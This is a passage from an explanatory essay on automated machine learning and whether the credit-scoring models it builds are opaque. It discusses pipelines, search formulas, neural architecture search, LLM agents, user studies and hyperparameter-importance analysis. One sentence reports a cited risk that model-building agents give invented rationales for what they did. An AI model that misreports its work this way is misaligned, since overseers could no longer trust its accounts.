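# Automated machine learning and the opacity of the models it builds

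## How machine learning is automated, and what it means for a model to be opaque

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes the steps of a machine-learning pipeline with little human work. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples to predict new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The pipeline consists of cleaning the raw data, constructing useful inputs from it, and fitting the model. Data scientists used to build each step by hand. AutoML automates the repetitive part of their job and lets people without their training build models.

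*LightAutoML* (Vakhrushev, Simakov and colleagues, 2021) traces automatic tuning to papers from the mid-1990s. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) dates the modern field from the 2013 release of Auto-WEKA, a program that picked both a learning method and its settings; the automated design of neural networks drew wide notice a few years later. The newest systems are agents built on large language models, which write the pipeline's code themselves. These agents were rare before 2023 and spread quickly by 2025, according to *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026).

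Each of these developments moved decisions from people to software. This may make the resulting models harder to understand, depending on which decisions moved and what a person wants to understand.

### A table of loans in the pipeline

A small public table from a German bank has 1,000 rows, one per customer, and 20 columns, including the balance of the checking account and the length of the loan in months, its amount and its purpose. Another column records whether the customer defaulted, and 300 did. Schmitt (2024), in *Explainable Automated Machine Learning for Credit Decisions*, ran the AutoML system of H2O, an open-source platform, on this table and on a larger one of credit-card customers in Taiwan. For comparison, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, prepared a similar table by hand from the records of the peer-to-peer lender Lending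 Club.

Somebody first has to clean the data, which means deciding what counts as a default, how to handle blanks and what type of data each column holds. Schwartz and colleagues kept only the loans that borrowers had fully paid or that the lender had written off, coded them 0 and 1, and filled blanks with the column's average. Column types matter because numbers can stand for categories. In the Taiwan table, marital status appears as 1, 2 or 3, and a program that takes those codes for quantities will treat "other" as three times "married". In a bank with thousands of columns, sorting out the types takes data scientists hours.

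Vakhrushev and colleagues built their system, LightAutoML, for a large European financial company that had this problem. The software converts each column in several ways (as a raw number, as bands of numbers, as a category), measures how well each version sorts the customers by outcome, and applies ten fixed rules to the scores to choose the column's type. Its choice sometimes differs from a human's, which the designers accept because they wanted the type that helps prediction most. So even at the cleaning stage, the reason for the software's choice can be of a different kind from an analyst's.

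Feature construction turns the cleaned columns into inputs, or features, that a model can use. Schwartz and colleagues averaged the upper and lower ends of each borrower's credit-score range into one number. They also split categories such as home ownership and loan purpose into yes-or-no columns, one per category, which is called one-hot encoding, and ended up with 87 features. LightAutoML chooses the encoding with the same kind of scoring as before, then by default drops features that contribute nothing to a trial model. Users who want a smaller model can choose a stricter setting, which looks for a small set of features that still predicts almost as well. On the company's own data, the stricter setting cut prediction time by more than a third and lowered the AUC from 0.804 to 0.798, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

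The next step is to choose a learning algorithm. Banks mostly use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. H2O tries several families of models: linear models like logistic regression, two kinds of random forest (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and neural networks. Every family has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a tree or the size of each learning step. Analysts used to adjust these by trial and error or leave them at their defaults. LightAutoML sets some by rules of thumb based on dataset size, stops adding trees once the score on held-back data stops improving, and can search for good values for the rest.

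The last step is ensembling, which combines several models into one. A person might average two or three favourites. H2O builds two "stacked" ensembles, in which a small linear model learns how much weight to give each of the others. One ensemble uses every model trained so far, and the other uses the best model from each family. H2O then ranks all the models and ensembles on a leaderboard. In Schmitt's account, the leading model for both tables used gradient boosting.

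Schmitt still did several things by hand before the search began: discarding repaid loans at random until the two classes were equal in number, one-hot encoding the data, setting aside a fifth of the rows for testing and choosing AUC as the metric. The makers of the software had already made other choices, which neither the user nor the search revisits. According to *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019), most systems of that period used a single fixed pipeline shape, with some cleaning steps, one round of feature selection, one preprocessing step and exactly one model.

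### The search as a formula

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the choice of algorithm and settings its standard form. They called it the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

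Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of candidate algorithms and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of all combinations of settings that algorithm allows, $\lambda$ is one combination, and $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is the algorithm with those settings. The data are split into $k$ equal parts. In round $i$ the algorithm trains on $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$, which is all the parts but one, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of cases it gets wrong on the remaining part, $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$. With 1,000 loans and $k = 5$, each round trains on 800 and checks on 200, and each loan is used for checking once. The sum divided by $k$ is the average validation loss. "Argmin" means the choice of algorithm and settings that makes this average smallest, written $A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}$.

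Thornton and colleagues then treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree of hyperparameters. When the root is set to "random forest", the search ignores the settings for neural networks. This let one search program cover all 39 classifiers in WEKA, a popular software package, along with its feature selection methods.

The formula's only goal is to minimise error on held-back data. A six-line decision tree and an ensemble of 500 trees with the same loss are therefore equally good solutions, even though a person can read only the six-line tree. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a call for AutoML designed around its users, point out that interpretability is hard to express in such a metric in advance.

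Trying every combination would take far too long, since each trial means training a model $k$ times. Bayesian optimisation chooses a limited number of trials well, and it suits functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*). The program fits a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly predicts the loss of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one score for the value of a trial. The program runs the setting with the highest score, updates the surrogate with the result and repeats until time runs out. Auto-WEKA scores candidates by expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0)]$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest error so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the unknown error of the candidate. Suppose the lowest error is 25%. A candidate certain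 to reach 24% has an expected improvement of one percentage point. A candidate with even odds of 20% and 32% has an expected improvement of 2.5 points, although its average of 26% is worse than the present best, because a failed trial loses only time. The search therefore explores unfamiliar settings as well as refining good ones, and it records every setting it tried and the error of each.

### Searching for the layout of a network

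A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple operations, and somebody has to decide which operations to use and how to connect them. Neural architecture search automates that decision. The layout is a graph, so it does not reduce to a handful of independent settings such as learning rate and tree depth. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the basic problem on two levels:

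$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^{*}(a), a\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*}(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted layouts and $a$ is one of them. The right-hand side describes training, which finds the weights $w$ that best fit the training data for layout $a$. The left-hand side describes how the trained networks are compared on validation data.

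Any such method has three parts. The search space is the layouts the program can choose from. The search strategy, such as Bayesian optimisation or an evolutionary process, determines which layout to try next. The performance estimate predicts how good a layout is without training it fully, for example by extrapolating from the early part of its learning curve. In the popular "one-shot" methods, the strategy and the estimate merge because candidate networks share weights instead of training separately.

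How strange the results can be depends mostly on the search space. NASNet, a well-known example, contains about $10^{35}$ layouts, but its designers fixed the outer skeleton and let the program search only over small repeated blocks, because the best hand-built networks consisted of repeated blocks. NAS-Bench-101 has 423,624 layouts and was inspired by two hand-built image networks, ResNet and Inception. White and colleagues describe a trade-off between a narrow space full of human choices, which makes good networks easy to find, and a wide space of primitive parts, which takes longer to search but may yield something new.

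### Agents that write the pipeline

All the methods described so far choose from a set of options that someone defined beforehand. A model-building agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and revises a pipeline by itself. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes the loop that coding agents share: observe the situation, edit a file or run a command, observe the result, and repeat. The agent has no predefined set of options and searches among possible programs directly, which *MLE-STAR* (2025) presents as the main difference from older AutoML.

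Given the German table, an agent could divide the loan amount by the number of months to estimate the monthly burden, though no designer listed that feature. *TabFM-Auto* (2026) works this way. Its agent uses the column names and task description to write explicit pipeline code, while the underlying prediction model stays frozen.

Giving an agent more freedom does not guarantee a more accurate model. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit a small neural network from end to end on four datasets, for 50 rounds each, keeping every change that improved the validation score. This cost 20 to 50 dollars per dataset and ended 0.1% behind classical tuning with the same number of trials. They attribute the result to the agent's habit of returning to a few techniques and judging one edit at a time. They then had the agent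 write alternative modules once per type of model, for about 10 dollars and without seeing the data, and used a classical tuner to search among them. This came out 1.3% ahead on the same four datasets, and the average gain across 45 datasets was 0.6%. Four datasets are a small test of the end-to-end agent, so that finding may not hold for long, but the study does show that an agent can write the options for a classical tuner, whose search still leaves its usual record.

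An agent working alone leaves behind code and its own account of what it did, rather than a uniform list of settings and scores. Du and colleagues list invented rationales as one of the risks.

### What a person may want to know

Suppose a bank uses one of these models. A customer whose application failed asks why. The bank's auditor asks how the model uses age or income across all customers. The head of the credit department asks why the bank uses this model when the old logistic regression scored nearly as well.

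The customer asks how the fitted model turns inputs into a prediction in a single case, and the auditor asks how it does so in general. Model opacity is the difficulty of answering these questions. The head of the department asks how and why this model was selected over others, and the difficulty of answering that is process opacity.

Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction between the pipeline, which the data pass through, and the workflow, which is what people or programs do to arrive at a pipeline. They note that one can be more interpretable than the other, although such mismatches were not especially common in the research they surveyed. For example, a search through 10,000 configurations with no log might return a six-line decision tree that anyone can read, but nobody could say why the search selected it. Conversely, an analyst might document every step in building an ensemble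 that nobody can follow.

Lindauer and colleagues observe that experts in the subject, such as doctors or loan officers, mainly want to understand the final model, while machine-learning practitioners also want to know why the AutoML system returned it. *Whither AutoML?* (2021), an interview study, describes a user who could get neither explanation. The user's AutoML tool had reported 94% accuracy, but the model was far less accurate when the user ran it independently. The user spent a couple of hours examining the model, learned little, and went back to building models by hand.

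### Readable models and explained models

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that any single definition fits every field, but says that such a model usually has a constrained form, such as a limit on the number of inputs or a rule that predicted risk can't fall as debt rises. Logistic regression is the standard example in lending. It gives each input one weight, $\beta$, and a one-unit rise in that input multiplies the odds of default by $e^{\beta}$ for every applicant. If the weight on loan length were 0.05 per month, each extra month would raise the odds by about 5%, and an extra year would multiply them by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

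Real risks seldom follow such straight lines. An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$, and $g$ converts between the total and the scale of the prediction, such as a probability. The last sum holds optional terms for pairs of inputs. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model of this kind, the explainable boosting machine, as software. The machine learns the curves by boosting with small trees, one input at a time in rotation. Each finished curve works as a lookup table, so a person can read off the contribution of an applicant's income, do the same for the other inputs and add up the results.

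When Schwartz and colleagues fitted such a model to the Lending Club loans, the separate curves sensibly showed risk rising with the size of the loan and falling with income. But the term for the pair made less sense, because it assigned more risk to people with high salaries and small loans than to people with low salaries and large ones. An interpretable model can thus contain a pattern that looks wrong, but a loan officer can see it on a plot and object.

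A black box is a model whose structure is too complex for a person to follow directly. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, is an example. Its prediction is also a sum, $\hat{y} = \sum_k f_k(x)$, but each $f_k$ is a tree that may use many inputs together. The effect of income therefore depends on the loan's purpose, its length and whatever else the trees combine with it, and no single curve can show it. Rudin also applies the term to any model that its owner keeps secret, so a three-line rule can be a black box in this sense.

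A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME fits a simple model to cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP, the method Schmitt used, divides a prediction among the inputs. For each input, such as the account balance, it averages how far the prediction moves when that input is revealed to the model, across the possible orders of revealing the inputs. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice programs use shortcuts or approximations. For the leading model on the German table, the most influential inputs were the account balance, the credit amount, the record of earlier payments and the length of the loan. A loan officer can learn from this where the model's predictions mostly come from, but not how the model calculates them. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes.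 A separate method can produce an unfaithful explanation, a risk that reading the model itself avoids.

These distinctions separate three views of how automation affects understanding. The first is that AutoML adds process opacity to model opacity. Two of the 19 users interviewed for *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) summed up this complaint by calling AutoML a "double black-box". The second is that a recorded search is easier to inspect than an analyst's undocumented habits, since, as Lindauer and colleagues note, a search collects data on every configuration it tries. The third, which follows from Rudin's argument, is that understanding depends mainly on the type of model, whoever or whatever designed it.

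## The view that automation adds a second layer of opacity

The "double black-box" complaint amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A complex model is hard to read, whoever builds it.
2. When software picks the model, users can't see the search that led to it either.
3. Nobody holds the reasons for the design, because nobody designed it.
4. Anyone who wants to understand the result therefore has two things to explain, the model and the search, instead of the model alone.

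Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *XAutoML*, likewise describe AutoML systems, from the user's perspective, as "a black-box that creates another black-box". They argue that users who can see into neither cannot make an informed and accountable decision about whether to use the model. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, argue that automation should remove the need for people to take part but leave them the option, and that users who cannot see the process cannot add knowledge that would improve the model. They also explain why the problem may persist. Automation exists to free people from certain operations, so work on making those operations visible can look wasteful and may even draw people back into them.

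The premise about complex models is sound, but it applies only when the search returns a complex model. A biomedical researcher interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* got a very complicated pipeline from an open-source tool for a regression problem (predicting a number rather than a category). The researcher then restricted the search to elastic net, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, which worked better. This is a single case, but it shows that the complexity came from the list of options the tool could search, which the user could shorten.

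### What users can see of the search

Sun and colleagues held their 19 interviews between May and July 2022, mostly with engineers and researchers in technology, healthcare and universities. They divide the complaint about transparency into one about AutoML's outcomes and one about its process. Most platforms gave some information about the outcome, such as the importance of each input to the suggested model, but hardly any about how the search had found that model. Sun and colleagues suggest that vendors regard their search methods as trade secrets and may also think ordinary users have no use for the details. One engineer said that cloud customers could not even download their finished model, because the vendor considered it corporate property.

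Users made up for this with their own checks. A software engineer at an insurance company compared AutoML's new credit scores with those from the company's earlier model, and trusted the new scores only to the extent that they were close to the old ones. This catches large errors, but it also counts against a model that differs because it is better. Another user looked at how the error on training, validation and test data changed during training, and trusted the result if the curves made sense. A third randomly sampled searches and compared the accuracy and speed of the models they found. Users can learn from such checks whether a model works, but not much about how it works.

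Six of the 19 also drew their own charts, partly because they had to explain results to clients. One called the automatic charts ugly, uninformative and hard to understand. So a platform can give its expert users enough information for themselves but little they can show to others.

One user in the same study, a machine-learning researcher at a retail company, had the opposite experience. The researcher said that the company's internal platform displayed the progress of every task and a table of the differences between them. This made AutoML "no longer a black box", the researcher said, and let the team drop unpromising settings from later searches. Vendors' secrecy does not seem to be the only thing that makes a search opaque, since Sun and colleagues list both of the "double black-box" users under in-house tools. Their list may not be fully reliable, though, because it puts the researcher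 with the internal platform under commercial tools.

*Whither AutoML?* reports that commercial cloud services also varied around 2020. Google's offered only high-level information about the final model, while Microsoft's and Amazon's summarised the models they had explored. Amazon's could also export its code and intermediate results to a notebook, where users can read and rerun the code. Even so, the 16 interviewees gave the cloud tools their lowest marks for transparency. Hidden searches are therefore common in commercial products, but automation doesn't require them.

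*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML* (Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of such reports. It draws on 54 academic sources and 108 others, such as blog posts and business reports, and lists 25 limitations. The two most common, each reported in 16 sources, are that the tools lack transparency and that they do not replace data scientists. In one example, Google's AutoML Vision gave users no log or report of its search for a network layout and settings. All the review's sources date from 2017 to 2022, so it can't show what the tools are like today. The 16 sources on transparency are also not all new evidence, because they include *Whither AutoML?*.

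In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) audited eight tools on hiring data, including the commercial platforms DataRobot and Dataiku and the free library AutoGluon. He used each tool as a business user without training might. Most showed final fairness figures without explaining what had caused a bias, and users often could not trace which actions had affected fairness. This was an expert's audit rather than a study of users, and it focused more on fairness than on the search for a model, but it suggests that weak explanations had not disappeared by 2025.

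### Who holds the reasons for the design

Users can see how an automated search runs and still not understand the model it builds, so removing the first layer of opacity can leave the second in place. A researcher interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* used an open-source tool to build networks that detect brand logos, and gave it five out of five for visibility. The tool could log anything, saved every run and let the researcher explore each network's layout. Yet the researcher had "no idea what it's doing" after looking at the chosen layout, which had connections all over the place and unconventional types of layers. The researcher would not approve such a network for production without having helped to build it.

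Other interviewees described what they lose when they don't build the model themselves. A product manager who worked on fraud detection at a large retailer said that AutoML lets people skip much of the learning, and that their missing knowledge becomes apparent when a business colleague asks how the model decides on a transaction. The manager then had to read the documentation of about 300 algorithms. Six of the 16 interviewees returned to building models by hand for critical projects, because they had to justify the layout, settings and predictions. One of Sun and colleagues' interviewees, a data scientist at a travel company, would leave only simple, repetitive work to the tools, because a tool cannot take responsibility for a decision.

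An automated choice does have a reason behind it, however. The search chose the model because it had the lowest validation error of all those it tried. That reason is accurate, and anyone with the scores can check it, but it explains little. Zöller and colleagues note that AutoML systems tend to produce candidates that differ greatly in design but hardly at all in performance. If ten very different pipelines score within a fraction of a percentage point of one another, a different random split of the data could easily have put another one first, so there may be little more to say about why this one was chosen. A person choosing among the ten could have preferred the one that treats income sensibly and given an auditor that reason.

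But people don't always have such good reasons for their choices. A neuroscience researcher in *Whither AutoML?* liked that the tool chose models by the statistical properties of the data, whereas the researcher tended to choose familiar types. A company also loses a person's unwritten reasons when that person leaves. The product manager who complained about the 300 algorithms valued the tool because its record of past work would stay with the company if the manager quit.

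This weakens the claim that automation turns one thing to explain into two. A hand-built model also has a history of choices, and someone has to explain that history if the auditor asks. Automation takes away a person who can answer questions about judgement, such as why the model includes one input and leaves out another. How much that matters depends on how good the person's answers would have been, which none of these interviews measured.

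### What happens when people see more

If the problem is that automated tools hide information, showing that information should help. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested this in three studies. In the first, four computer science graduate students spent half an hour with each of four commercial tools, thinking aloud as they built models from a table of the Titanic's passengers. All four said they didn't understand what the tools were doing. Two also wanted to know more about the data, and one wanted to know which models the tool had considered. Each student preferred a different tool.

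In the second study, 20 students with some experience of machine learning reviewed screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, which had built four pipelines for deciding on loan applications. Each student saw a basic packet, with accuracy figures, performance charts and the importance of each input, and a fuller packet about the same run. For half the students, the fuller packet added charts of how each input's values were distributed, with written notes, and for the other half it added a diagram of how the tool had constructed new features. Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the fuller ones, and average self-rated understanding was 3.6 and 4.0. Only 3 of the 20 would have deployed one of the models after seeing the basic packet, compared with 16 after seeing a fuller one.

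These effects are large for such modest additions, which is a reason to be careful with the measure. Trust can evidently rise a long way without anyone gaining insight into the model. The models were the same in every packet, and the charts of input values describe only the data, not how a model reaches its predictions or how the search found it. Seven of the ten students who saw those charts would have deployed a model. Nine of the ten who saw the diagram would have done so, but the difference is too small to mean much in groups of this size.

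In the third study, the same 20 students sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by its importance for trust. They ranked measures of the model's performance first, then charts of that performance, then how the tool had prepared the raw data. Charts of the input values came fifth and sixth. The model's hyperparameters and the method of searching for them came last, just below the construction of features. The students therefore valued one of the two additions far more than the other, although both had raised their trust by about the same amount.

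Zöller and colleagues repeated the exercise with 24 cards and a more varied group of 36 people: 16 data scientists, 11 experts in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing, and 9 AutoML researchers. Nearly everyone again ranked performance first, and explanations of the model's behaviour came second. The AutoML researchers cared significantly more than the others about how a system chooses its pipelines and settings. The experts from other fields cared more about what the columns in the data meant, and many said they lacked the background to use technical details. If these rankings are a fair guide, the search adds a second thing to explain mainly for people who build, tune or repair such systems, which fits what Lindauer and colleagues observed.

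Zöller and colleagues then built XAutoML, a free tool for examining a search after it has finished. It ranks all the candidates. For any one of them it can show the pipeline, the importance of each input and a small decision tree that imitates the model, with an estimate of how closely the tree matches it. A time-lapse view replays the pipelines and settings in the order the search tried them, and another view lists the members of an ensemble and their weights. One of the AutoML researchers used the replay on a system that was supposed to build longer and longer pipelines. Late in the run, a bug made the system favour very short ones. The log file contained the same information, but with the tool the researcher noticed the pattern in under two minutes.

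To evaluate the tool, the same 36 people first worked through a typical notebook, which showed a text description of the best pipeline, its test error and a chart of the error during the search. They then answered a questionnaire, used XAutoML for a series of tasks and answered the same questions again.

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
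|---|---|---|
| I understand what the proposed model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| I have an idea what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| I have enough information to decide whether to use the model | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

Data scientists' average score for understanding the search rose from 2.88 to 4.19, while the score for experts from other fields rose only from 2.84 to 3.37. So displaying the search mostly helps people who already know something about searching. Everyone saw the notebook first, and nobody tried another visual tool, so part of the gains may come from practice or from having any charts at all.

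The participants also completed 96% of the tasks, which mostly asked them to find information in the tool. That is firmer evidence than their opinion of their own understanding, which could mislead. The less people knew about machine learning, the more they tended to believe they understood the model (the correlation was −0.33). Novices repeated the goal of the task when interviewers asked them what the model did. With XAutoML, most experts from other fields soon rejected the system's recommended model after looking at the imitation tree and the performance figures. They needed an explanation of the model, rather than of the search, to correct their earlier misplaced confidence.

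The interviews and experiments show that many users perceive AutoML as opaque and that more information raises their trust. Several interviewees compared AutoML's results with those of hand-built models, but none of the studies measured which kind of model was easier to inspect. A direct test would give people two equally accurate models, one built by hand and one found by a search, and count how often they could predict each model's output or find a fault planted in it.

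### How a pipeline can make a readable model unreadable

Automation can also create opacity for technical reasons, even without secrecy or a complex model. Zöller and colleagues point out that when a system builds an entire pipeline, an interpretable model at the end does not explain the whole pipeline, because the earlier steps may have changed what the model's inputs mean.

Take an additive model of loan risk, with one curve per input and no terms for pairs. Suppose the search has put a principal component analysis in front of it. This common step replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Let $x_1$ be the amount of a loan and $x_2$ its length, both rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Larger loans tend to run longer, and for two such columns the first weighted sum is

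$$z = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose the model learns that $z$ contributes $z^2$ to the risk score. Its plot is a simple U-shaped curve, which anyone can read. In terms of the original columns, however, the contribution is

$$z^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{2}$$

The middle term multiplies amount by length, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other, which is called an interaction. When the amount rises from average to one standard deviation above, the score for a loan of average length goes from 0 to 0.5. For a loan two standard deviations longer than average, it goes from 2 to 4.5, an increase five times as large. For a loan two standard deviations shorter, it falls from 2 to 0.5. The same increase in the amount borrowed counts against one applicant and in favour of another, and a loan officer could not see this from the U-shaped plot. Inspecting the model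 for pair terms would not reveal it either, because the model has none in its own inputs.

The number of interactions grows as $z$ combines more columns. With 20 columns, $z^2$ contains 190 products of pairs. Other nonlinear functions of $z$ can create interactions among three or more columns.

Not every constructed feature causes this problem. If the model gives $z$ a fixed weight instead of a curve, no products appear, and a reader can easily calculate one weight for the amount and one for the length. Some features are also easy to understand directly. Schwartz and colleagues' averaged credit score involves almost the same arithmetic as $z$, but both of its parts measure the same thing, so the average does too. The loan amount divided by the number of months contains an interaction, but a loan officer knows it as the monthly burden and may find it clearer than its two parts. A new feature's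 effect on opacity depends mostly on whether the feature means something to the person reading the curve.

A search that minimises error cannot make that distinction, so it will keep a meaningless combination if the validation error falls even slightly. Many analysts do the same by hand, but software can try far more combinations, and nobody has to look at them along the way. When participants in Zöller and colleagues' study looked at the data between the steps of finished pipelines, some found steps that had no effect or were unnecessary.

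XAutoML offers a partial remedy. The user can select any point in the pipeline and get explanations in terms of the data at that point, so selecting the start gives explanations in terms of the original columns. But these are post-hoc explanations that approximate the pipeline as a whole, and an interpretable model was supposed to make such approximations unnecessary by letting the user read the model directly.

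Stacking has a similar effect at the other end of the pipeline. The final model in a stacked ensemble may be as simple as 0.5 times the output of a gradient-boosting model, plus 0.3 times that of a random forest, plus 0.2 times that of a neural network. The three weights are easy to read, but each applies to the output of a black box. Combining readable models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A person can follow a decision tree with eight end points, but a weighted sum of three such trees can sort applicants into as many as 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 groups, each with its own score.

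Additive models are an exception if the ensemble combines their scores before converting them to probabilities. The three income curves then merge into one weighted curve, as do the curves for every other input, so the ensemble is itself an additive model. If the ensemble averages the probabilities instead, the effect of income again depends on everything else about the applicant. The designer of an AutoML system can therefore keep a stacked ensemble readable by using only additive models and combining their scores, but this gives up any accuracy that other kinds of model would have added.

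## The view that a recorded search is easier to inspect than handwork

One view is that an automated search is easier to inspect than handwork because the program has a stated goal, a stated set of options and a log of every trial. On this view, analysts who build models by hand usually can't account for their designs, because they try things until something works and seldom write down the rest. People who call AutoML a "double black-box" are at least implicitly comparing it with a hand-built model, and the comparison favours the hand-built model only if its builder can account for the design.

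Holders of this view add that models built by hand can be opaque too. Nikitin, Pinchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Evolutionary Automated Machine Learning with Structural Sensitivity Analysis*, make this point briefly and then study only how a pipeline gets its design. If this view is right, automation makes the process of building a model less opaque but leaves the model itself as opaque as before. The bank's head of credit could use the log to find out why the search selected a boosted ensemble over logistic regression, but the log would not explain the customer's rejection.

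### What hand-tuning leaves behind

Machine-learning researchers jokingly call tuning by hand "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a process in which several graduate students are assigned to find a good layout and settings for a network. They start from an existing design, measure its performance and change things by trial and error, without a sound hypothesis. When a change helps a little, they continue in that direction until they have a publishable result, and then construct an explanation for it. Researchers also rarely report their failed attempts, partly because journals prefer positive results, and without the failures it is harder to work out why the successful version works.

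The number of failed trials also affects how far to trust the best result. Suppose an analyst tests 100 configurations on the same 200 loans, and all of them have a true accuracy of 75%. Chance moves each measured accuracy by about three percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 100 would reach about 83% on average. The real inflation would be smaller because all the configurations are tested on the same loans, but a reader can't allow for it without knowing that there were 100 trials. A log contains that number, which analysts often leave out of their reports.

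Gencoglu and colleagues criticise deep-learning research from within the field. They did not survey bank analysts' records, so readers can't judge from their account how large the gap in documentation is. They don't claim that AutoML solves the problem either. They think search methods have become so complicated that it is hard to tell which parts of a solution matter, and that many papers omit the tests that would settle this by removing one part at a time. An analyst can also log every trial by hand, and the methods described below would work on that log too, but a search program keeps the log automatically.

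### From a log to variance shares

A log is a table with one row per trial, containing the configuration and its score. It is hard to interpret because two trials usually differ in several hyperparameters at once. If the learning rate, the tree depth and the number of trees all changed, an analyst can't tell from the two scores which change made the difference. The usual solution is to fit a surrogate model to the trials, as Bayesian optimisation does to guide its search. The analyst can then estimate the effect of one hyperparameter by varying it and averaging the surrogate's predictions over the others.

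Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, used a random forest as the surrogate and divided the variation in its predictions by functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA). Let $U$ be a group of one or more hyperparameters, and let $\hat{a}_U(\theta_U)$ be the average predicted score when the group has the values $\theta_U$ and all other hyperparameters range evenly over their options. The effect of the group is what remains of this average after subtracting the effects of every smaller group $W$ inside it:

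$$\hat{f}_U(\theta_U) = \hat{a}_U(\theta_U) - \sum_{W \subsetneq U} \hat{f}_W(\theta_W)$$

The smallest group is the empty one, and its effect is the overall mean. The importance of a group is its share of the total variance:

$$F_U = \frac{V_U}{V}, \qquad V_U = \frac{1}{\lVert\Theta_U\rVert} \int \hat{f}_U(\theta_U)^2 \, d\theta_U$$

Here $\lVert\Theta_U\rVert$ is the size of the group's range of values, so $V_U$ is the average squared effect of the group. $V$ is the variance of the predictions across all configurations.

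Suppose a search varies only the learning rate and the tree depth of a boosting model, with two options each, and measures these accuracies:

| | Shallow trees | Deep trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| High learning rate | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The search tried every combination, so the calculation needs no surrogate. The averages for the learning rate lie 0.08 below and above the overall mean of 0.79, which gives a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064. Those for depth lie 0.04 below and above it, which gives 0.0016. If the two effects added up, the high rate with deep trees would score 0.79 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.91. It scores 0.94, and the other three combinations also differ from their sums by 0.03, so the interaction has a variance of 0.0009. The total variance is 0.0089, of which the learning rate accounts for about 72%,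 depth for 18% and the interaction for 10%.

Hutter and colleagues checked the method on a program that sorts documents into topics. Other researchers had already run this program with all 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. The surrogate closely reproduced the true averages from a random 100 of these combinations. The batch size, which is the number of documents the program processes at a time, explained 65% of the variation in the quality of the results. Another 18% came from an interaction between the batch size and the rate at which the program forgets earlier documents. The forgetting rate explained 54% of the variation in running time, and the batch size explained 21%.

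They then applied the method to logs from Auto-WEKA, whose search space has 768 hyperparameters. In the five datasets they list, the choice of model type explained between 31% and 58% of the variation, and no other hyperparameter explained more than 23%. This gives the head of credit a partial answer, because the choice with the largest effect is one that a person can discuss. Some of these logs were short, however. One had 99 trials, which is enough to reveal the largest effects among so many hyperparameters but few of the small ones.

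A hyperparameter can also explain a large share of the variation without being worth tuning. For one set of problems given to CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, single hyperparameters explained 55% of the variation across all configurations but only 2% among the best quarter. Most of the overall variation came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults, because changing them could ruin the result but not improve it.

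### Dividing the credit for an improvement

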